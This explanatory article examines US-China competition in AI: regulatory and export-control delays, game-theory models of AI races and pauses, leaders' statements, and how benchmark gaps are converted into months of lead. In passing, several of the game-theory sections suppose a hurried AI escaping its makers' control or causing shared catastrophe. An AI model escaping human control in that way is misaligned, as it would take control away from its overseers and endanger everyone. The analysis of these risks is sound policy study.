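# Competition between states in AI and the effects of regulatory delay

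## Background: who is competing, and two kinds of delay

Governments compete in artificial intelligence (AI) by trying to ensure that their own country has the most capable AI systems and gets the most use out of them. The main competitors are the United States and China. Britain, France, South Korea and Canada also build some advanced models, but on a far smaller scale. The European Union has few leading developers and matters mostly for the rules it makes.

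Rules affect the competition between states because they can delay companies. A company waiting for a safety review, an export licence or a building permit may lose ground to a foreign competitor that does not have to wait. In May 2026 President Donald Trump called off an executive order on AI a few hours before the signing ceremony. According to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Twelve days later he signed an order on the same subject.

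### Who builds the models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. At the end of 2026, these include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies build nearly all of them. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from a university. So states mostly compete indirectly, through what they fund, buy, permit and forbid.

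American institutions had a hand in 50 of those 2025 models, Chinese ones in 30 and South Korean ones in 5, while France, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. "Notable" is a generous word, though. The compilers pick the list by hand, and a model can get onto it by being much cited or historically important as well as by being the best, so thirty notable Chinese models are not thirty models at the frontier. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single capability score, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. (Its table puts Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, since the lab has its headquarters in London and an American owner.)

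Chinese AI developers include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's parent ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models are American. The best Chinese models, most of which anyone can download for free, are some months behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with a score of 65, while the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

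### What goes into a model

Building a frontier model takes computing power, data, researchers and a great deal of money.

Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. By Stanford HAI's figures, the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that started level with a rival but added nothing for a year would end up with less than a third of the rival's compute. American developers already have several times as much compute as Chinese ones.

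Developers spend this compute in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge sample of the public internet, and all developers use much the same data. In post-training, the developer trains the model on chosen examples and practice tasks. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Post-training needs specialised data, and raw text is a poor substitute. This weakens the old idea that the country with the most data wins.

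The United States has more AI researchers than any other country, many of them of Chinese origin. The Next Web (2026) puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude state funding, so the ratio of total investment is probably less lopsided.

China's great strength is electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, as the writer Dan Wang notes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Cheap power helps Chinese firms run less efficient chips, as Qian points out, but it only partly makes up for their shortage of advanced ones.

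### Why people count the lead in months

Test scores alone are hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026. That looks like a near tie, but estimates from the same year that measure the gap in time put China about half a year behind.

A gap in months usually means the time since the leader was where the follower is now. This is the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. It is a forecast, and it can differ a good deal from the backward-looking gap because the follower may cover the same ground faster or slower than the leader did.

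A gap in scores can be converted into months only if the top score rises at a steady pace. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model seven points below the top is about six months behind.

Measuring a lead in months is also attractive in politics because reviews and permits take months too, so the delay can be subtracted from the lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, reasoned this way when he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the same calculation, although he wants AI development to go more slowly. In an essay that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and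 that beyond this point Chinese projects will pull ahead.

### Some terms

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger model. Developers routinely do it with their own systems to make small versions of large ones. The dispute is over outsiders, who can send a rival's model millions of queries and train on the answers. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says this lets a company skip a significant part of the training process but never all of it. *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (DW, 2026) reports that American labs and the White House accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, and that Beijing calls the accusations baseless. Distillation is one form of spillover, which is any progress a follower makes because a leader went first.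 Other forms include theft and reading published research.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can adapt the model, and they can also remove its safeguards. Open-weight models can still be hard to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, needs data-centre chips, most of which are American. Chinese models tend to be open and American ones closed, but some American companies publish weights, and Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 closed.

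Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to other countries. The United States imposed its main controls on China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

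Pacing means deliberately improving frontier models more slowly than is possible, without stopping. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, distinguishes pacing from holding a finished model longer before release. Holding a model longer makes the public wait but doesn't slow the growth of the lab's capabilities.

### Two kinds of delay

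People use "regulatory delay" for two different things.

Imposed delay is time that a rule, review or permit adds before a developer may train, build, release or sell. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that Trump signed, is a mild example. In it, he told federal agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, partly using classified tests of their hacking ability. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence.

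On paper, then, the delay is between zero and 30 days. It may well be zero for a company that would have spent those weeks testing the model anyway.

Delay in acting is the time a government takes to adopt, correct or enforce a policy while rivals keep advancing. The chip controls are an example. In October 2023 BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover a Chinese company renting time on chips in another company's data centre, for instance in Malaysia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity at all. BIS backed a bill to extend its powers. Meanwhile Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand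 became top-ten importers of AI chips. BIS posted a rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, about 37 months after the October 2023 rule.

It is disputed whether those 37 months were a delay in enforcing a ban or in adopting one, because BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered renting all along. Either way, Chinese companies could rent for most of that time without much fear of the law. The access seems to have been useful, since Tom's Hardware reports, citing Reuters, that Zhipu has postponed releases as its supply of advanced chips has shrunk.

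An imposed delay slows whoever has to obey a rule, often the country's own developers. A delay in acting leaves somebody, often a rival, unrestricted for longer. Ending one kind of delay can create the other. The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. For an official worried about Beijing, this ends a long delay in acting, but it also makes an American firm wait for a licence before selling those chips in Brazil.

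### Where delay can enter

Delays can occur at four main points between planning a data centre and an office worker using a new tool.

1. Building data centres. Permits, grid connections and power supply can all hold up construction. Wang, in Freedom Frequency, credits China with making sure that no data centre goes short of electricity, which the United States has not matched. The effect on models comes later, when the missing chips would have been training something.
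2. Training. A government could cap the compute that a developer uses, or restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. Export controls reach a rival here as well, by keeping chips out of its hands. Single training runs can already last more than 100 days.
3. Release. A review can hold a finished model. While it does, the lab can go on using the model in-house and start on the successor.
4. Use by firms. A company that only buys AI inherits every delay further up. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn that the 30-day window could put off such companies' access to new capabilities. A month lost here leaves a country's score on a capability index exactly where it was, though the economy may feel it.

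A month's delay matters more at some of these points than at others. The delays do not simply add up, because a company can build its next data centre while officials are still testing its last model.

### What "N months" would require

The claim that a policy will set a country back N months depends on two assumptions. A three-month review before release, for example, would set a country back three months only if the schedule had no slack to absorb it and the delay carried over to the next model.

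Rivals would also have to keep up their speed during the delay, which is doubtful if some of that speed comes from following the leader. ChinaTalk gives an example in which distillation and other kinds of following are worth six months to Chinese labs, and American labs then hold their models back for an extra six months. The Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change.

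A country that plans to give up three months of its lead needs to know how long its rival will take to reach the leader's current level. The usual estimate of a lead, given in months, measures only how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. It is also far from obvious that the frontier is the right place to measure a lead if a government wants productive factories, a strong army or secure computer networks.

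## Why governments race: the models and the stated reasons

A government that slows its own AI developers has to guess what its rivals will do. Since 2013, researchers have built several small models of an AI race using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of the models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Politicians seldom mention the models, but in their speeches they make assumptions about how much the winner would gain and how dangerous it is to hurry, and the models' results depend heavily on both.

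### Two games that look alike

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing as a payoff table before arguing against it. Two states, A and B, can each race or hold back. The middle column below gives the paper's payoffs for A, with higher numbers for outcomes A prefers, and the right-hand column changes one of those numbers. B faces the same payoffs with the roles swapped.

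| What the states do | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A should race whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

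In the right-hand column, racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because a rushed AI could escape its makers' control or because the winner could not dominate the loser. A now does better to hold back if B does, but should still race if B races. This leaves two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both hold back, and both states prefer the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but lose it if one of them leaves to chase a hare.

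In a stag hunt, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 80% likely to do the same. At 70%, holding back is worth 2.1 on average and racing is worth 2.35. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back.

The two games therefore call for different policies. A treaty between states in a prisoner's dilemma has to change the payoffs, for example with sanctions heavy enough to bring that 4 below 3. In a stag hunt both states already want to keep the treaty, but each needs a way to see that the other is keeping it. A domestic rule that slows a country's own laboratories is a loss in the prisoner's dilemma unless something binds the rival as well. In a stag hunt the rule is a gamble that may succeed by convincing the rival that the restraint is genuine.

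Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. In their version, racing alone and mutual restraint are each worth 3 and mutual racing is worth 1, which puts it exactly on the border between the two games.

### What decides which game it is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out which conditions put two countries in one game or the other. In their RAND Corporation model, one country develops AGI first and gets a prize worth F, while the other gets a smaller benefit, S. If either country hurries, both suffer a loss c, which stands for dangers such as an uncontrolled AI or a war. Countries that move at the same pace have an even chance of coming first. If only one hurries, the careful country has a smaller chance, x.

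Hurrying alone then gains a country (0.5 − x)(F − S). If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a stag hunt, where both hurrying and both being careful are stable outcomes. Suppose the first prize is 10, the second is 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of winning against a hurrying one. Hurrying alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and the first prize is worth 8 more than the second, so the country gains 2. If the shared loss c is 1, both countries will hurry. If it is 3, they can both be careful.

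In this formula, a regulatory delay changes a country's odds of coming first. The loss from a rule that slows its developers is the drop in those odds multiplied by the difference between the first prize and the second. Even a long delay causes little loss if it hardly changes the odds, or if second place is nearly as good as first. The length of the delay is not always a good guide to the drop in odds, and it does not measure the difference between the prizes.

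The shared cost deters racing less than it might seem to. In the RAND model, both countries bear the full cost c as soon as one of them hurries. A country that expects its rival to hurry gains no safety from restraint, so it may as well hurry too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model in which players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. The strength of the deterrent depends largely on whether one country's caution makes the world safer when the other isn't cautious. It might, if the careful country still has a fair chance of coming first.

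Abraham and colleagues at RAND also let the countries choose again in each round, with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A country can also threaten to race in every later round if its rival cheats once, but the threat only works if the country can detect cheating, which is why they emphasize verification so much. Their model also implies that believing AGI is close makes restraint harder, because fewer rounds are likely to remain in which to reward it.

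The model leaves out spillover from leader to follower, and the authors say that adding it would change the game. It also treats the gains from building AGI and from using it widely as one, though they may go to different countries.

### The security dilemma

States can end up racing even if none of them wants to dominate anyone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that the steps one country takes to become safer often make others less safe, whereas bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, Britain saw a weapon aimed at itself. Jervis thinks Britain was partly right but overlooked how its own navy already threatened Germany's trade and colonies.

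AI fits this pattern rather well. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government patch its own networks or break into another's, and a foreign observer can't easily tell which use the government intends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid that it was shifting, and could encourage them to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

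Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of a threat. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought that a Soviet bomb first would make catastrophe all but certain. People who argue about a six-month lead in AI are often having the same disagreement, and an exact figure for the lead wouldn't settle it.

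Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. Jervis points out that the author never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

### Racing to the precipice

The payoff tables above treat safety as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

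A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. The value of a success to the losers depends on "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The authors solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1.

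| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams that don't know their own or each other's skill take full precautions here, because skill varies so much that cutting corners isn't worth the risk. With five such teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning. A team's recklessness matters only if it wins, so each of the five loses less by being reckless.

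More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others than against one.

The authors were more surprised to find that information increases the risk of disaster. A team that knows it is well ahead can take precautions, but a team that knows a rival is close behind will drop them to stay in front. When all teams have full information, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is half a point ahead takes half the possible precautions and runs a 50% risk of disaster, while a leader who is a full point ahead takes every precaution. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of half a point is enough for complete safety, because the team behind no longer minds losing enough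 to take the risk.

In this model, a leader can trade its lead for safety, and when enmity is at its highest it can't safely give up more than that lead. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead is much the same idea. Governments in the model also have a reason to care about enmity, because it matters as much as the lead in determining how cautious a leader can safely be.

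Armstrong and colleagues find information dangerous, while the RAND paper recommends that countries share more of it, but they mean different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues mean knowledge of how capable each team is, whereas the RAND paper mainly wants each country to know whether the other is hurrying. An inspector who could confirm that a laboratory was taking precautions, without revealing how good its models were, would satisfy both, though that would be hard to arrange. The published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models show how close the race is but not how careful anyone is being.

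### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would stop work on superintelligence out of self-interest alone. Most of the researchers are from KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In their model, each state either races or pauses, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

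The result depends on four quantities. One is the capability gap, which is how far the frontrunner leads the laggard in compute, research and national wealth combined. Another is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where coming second is as good as coming first, to 1, where the winner takes all. A third is the harm from losing control, which is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be, and it can be far above 1.

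The authors describe the fourth quantity, uncertainty, as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. In their formulas, however, somebody always wins, and higher uncertainty acts like luck by making a lead count for less.

Different combinations lead to one of four situations:

- Preemption: the only stable outcome is that both race, even if both think it will probably end in ruin.
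- Trust: both racing and both pausing are stable, as in a stag hunt, and each state fears being the only one to pause.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- Safe Harmony: both find it best to pause.

The table shows the formulas' results when the winner takes all and uncertainty is low (0.1). A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 on the capability-gap scale, enough to make up a gap of 0.1 but not 0.2.

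| Capability gap | Cost of losing control: 1 | Cost: 2 | Cost: 5 | Cost: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (level) | Preemption | Trust | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 0.1 | Preemption | Preemption | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |
| 0.2 | Preemption | Subversion | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In the model, states move from Preemption to Trust to Safe Harmony as the harm they fear from a catastrophe grows. When no state is ahead, Preemption gives way to Trust at a harm of about 1.6, and Trust to Safe Harmony at about 8.9. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. A larger role for luck also lowers them. With the winner's advantage back at 1 and uncertainty doubled to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then much less likely to bring victory.

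A larger capability gap makes the leading state more willing to pause and the lagging state less willing. Whether that helps depends on how much the lagging state fears a catastrophe.

These results probably make a pause look easier than it is. In the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize, with no risk at all. This "pause" is closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a moratorium that might never end. The 15% risk is also an assumption. It is based on surveys of AI researchers, though the median forecast for human extinction is nearer 5%. At 5%, the border between Preemption and Trust for evenly matched rivals rises from 1.6 to about 2.9, so people who think racing is fairly safe will need to fear a catastrophe much more before they agree to stop.

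Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more afraid. They cite polls, open letters by researchers, the American executive order on AI safety of October 2023, the Bletchley summit in Britain that November, and a May 2024 agreement to link national safety institutes. These government actions are all more than two years old, and the White House has since talked about AI in very different terms.

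### What Washington, Beijing and London say

The American government's AI plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

In September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay in favour of slowing down, reporters asked Trump whether AI needed stricter regulation or a slower pace. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology but said that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating the risks.

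Later that month Trump told an audience at the White House that the race would have a winner and a loser, and that he doubted anyone could come second. The Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets noted in *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) that he gave no deadline or terms for the contest.

In the KU Leuven model's terms, Trump puts the winner's advantage at its maximum and the cost of losing control low. That combination gives Preemption in every row of the table above. If he is right on both points, racing is the sensible policy, and it follows that every month counts, as his former adviser Sacks said. Somebody who disagrees has to argue either that hurried AI is more dangerous than Trump assumes or that coming second is less harmful, and the two claims need different arguments.

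Beijing also rejects a slowdown, but for different reasons. After Amodei's essay, China's foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Many headlines attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Beijing, but it came from Global Times, a state-backed newspaper that accused Amodei of wanting to limit China's progress. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites Chinese experts who think that both the Americans who want to slow down and those who don't are trying to contain China.

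The suspicion has some basis. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that in the same essay Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad. Amodei wants to make a slower pace safe for the United States. From Beijing's perspective, a slowdown on those terms would lock in America's lead. This is an example of Jervis's security dilemma, which can arise even if neither side is lying.

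China's minister of state security wrote in an article that AI was a new arena of rivalry between great powers, and that some countries used national security as an excuse to restrict others' access to advanced technology. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* quotes the article in Russian.

Rao (2026), however, reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister also listed six main risks from AI, one of them a threat to the security of China's political regime. If the Communist Party worries that AI could loosen its grip on power, it may have its own reasons to hold some systems back. But that fear differs from the one in the KU Leuven model, where a catastrophe falls on everyone. The party's fear could lead to tight control at home without any interest in a joint pause.

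Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September. Moskovsky Komsomolets reported that by the end of the month the White House had announced an agreement with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents, and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had said Beijing was ready for dialogue. The channel is a modest step and doesn't slow either country down. On its own it doesn't let either government check what the other is training, which RAND researchers think an agreement would need to do. It might still help in a crisis, when each side has to guess whether an AI failure was an accident or an attack.

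Britain, by contrast, has proposed common limits. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to keep AI under human control. Britain has little prospect of building the best models itself, so it gives up less by proposing such limits than the United States or China would. Its call makes most sense if the great powers are in a stag hunt, where they would prefer to hold back together but don't trust each other to do so, because in a prisoner's dilemma a declaration without penalties would change nothing.

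### Is China running the same race?

Arguments for racing usually assume that the rival is racing too. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. In his account, China is running several races at once, with its companies trying to get more out of limited computing power, attract as many users as possible to their models, and put AI into robots, cars and other machines.

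This is partly out of necessity. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Chan put the 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion in total. He said the United States "would hold the decisive advantage" if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI. China therefore has good reason to prefer competing on something else.

There is evidence on the other side. Chan himself notes that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and that China's armed forces have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence. A chief executive's statements aren't state policy, but Beijing could adopt the goal quickly if it came to believe that superintelligence was achievable and valuable.

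Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an American sprint to AGI could convince China that it had to join in. Writing in 2025, they thought that no race to AGI had yet begun, because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that informed, rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they believed that others would. But in practice a government can't be sure what its rival intends, and a wrong guess may look very dangerous. Testimony about China's present goals won't much reassure anyone who thinks that AGI would let its owner rule the world.

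### What there is to win

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finishing line. Nobody talks about a GDP race, because there is no level of national income at which one country has won and the others have lost. AI would have a finishing line only if some level of it gave its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world. Without that, the loser can catch up later, so losing is much less frightening.

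Some researchers doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive military advantage. Rivals could use cyberattacks to hold the leader back, although better security might stop them. The usual reply is that AI will soon speed up AI research, so a small lead will become a huge one before anybody can react. But the leading country would then have to keep control of rapidly improving systems, which is harder to do in a hurry. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, which is when the risk of losing control would be highest. Even if the country kept control, whoever ran the project might have too much power for its democracy to survive.

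*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, criticizes a paper in which Anthropic argued that new military capabilities "will not diffuse slowly". It disputes the assumptions that transformative AI is close and that armies and economies will absorb it almost at once. On the first, its author has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away. The first objection is the weaker one, because a forecast that has been early for years can still come true.

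The objection about speed of use is stronger, but it applies to some uses of AI more than others. A government with a model that is good at finding software flaws can use it almost immediately. A swarm of drones also needs factories, training and a chain of command, so a few months' lead in models may matter little there.

Some researchers at RAND have dropped the idea that AI competition has a finishing line. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare for a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever path the technology takes, instead of trying to win or to slow things down. They want sturdier AI systems at home and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes a contest with several events and puts resilience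 and risk management at the centre of national strategy. If they are right, a delay that makes systems sturdier may improve a country's position even when it sets the country back some months at the frontier.

### Does a lead make cooperation easier?

Supporters of racing reply that even if no country can win outright, one that is ahead has room to be careful and can bargain from strength. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports a simple version of this argument from Trump, who said in September that winning would help to deal with AI's risks. Amodei, in a more detailed version, wants to use America's lead to slow down while seeking international limits with Beijing.

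The models partly support governments' stated reasons for racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when competitors know one another's positions, the winner acts more safely if its lead is larger. Jervis also says that states can trust others more easily when they have time and room for error. In the KU Leuven model, a frontrunner becomes more willing to pause as its lead grows.

But cooperation requires both countries to pause, and a lead gives the laggard more reason to race. Where the table above sets the harm from losing control at 5, a lead turns an uneasy Trust into Safe Harmony, because a catastrophe that bad is enough to stop the laggard as well. Where the harm is 2, the same lead undermines cooperation. Level rivals could agree to pause, but with a gap of 0.1 both race, and with a gap of 0.2 the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. A lead therefore helps cooperation only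 when the country behind is already very afraid of losing control of AI. Beijing's public statements show little sign of that fear so far.

If a country keeps its lead by denying its rival chips, the rival may conclude that talk of safety is a cover, as the Chinese minister did. Jervis warned that a state that makes itself safe by becoming much stronger than the others gives them a new reason to arm. In his view, a state is best placed to cooperate when it would suffer little if the other side cheated but a great deal if the agreement collapsed.

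## How a lead is measured in months

An estimate that China is six months behind in AI comes from a calculation with four steps. An analyst combines each model's results on many tests into one score and dates each model, usually by its release date. The analyst then takes the follower's best score to date, finds the first model from the leading country that beat it, and counts the months since that model came out. Each step involves a choice that can move the answer by several months.

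### One scale from many tests

Benchmarks are tests of AI models made up of questions or tasks, such as olympiad problems or bugs to fix in real software. A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because some benchmarks are far harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Analysts instead use item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates both each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the record of who got what right.

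The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, uses a simple formula in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's charts, 400 extra points of capability multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above a task's difficulty solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. The method can also estimate scores when some results are missing. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of its hacking puzzles and estimated the overall score from those.

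The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, analyzes whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that Epoch estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise as models improve. Benchmarks with steeper slopes are better at separating models of similar ability. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

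### Seven months on average

Epoch AI calculates the gap between the United States and China for each day. It takes the best Chinese score so far and works out how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or worse, counting scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months.

The gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, which can cut it by months at once. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, but Epoch AI found in a later analysis that no model since has stayed on top for much more than three months. There are now many more American models to compare a Chinese one with, which makes recent gaps easier to date than early ones, so the 14-month figure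 should probably count for less than the rest of the range.

### A worked example

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, has 145.05 points in the table that Epoch AI used for its seven-month average. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, with 146.76. It was released on 16 April 2025, 204 days (6.7 months) before Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.28 in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.03 on 25 March 2025. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, two very large models from February 2025, were both below 140.

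But OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before customers could use it. 145.05 is also only a best estimate, with an error band from 142.80 to 146.99. The table shows how changing either the date or the estimate affects the lag.

| What the analyst assumes | First American model above Kimi | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi scores 145.05, and o3 dates from its release | o3 (April 2025) | 6.7 |
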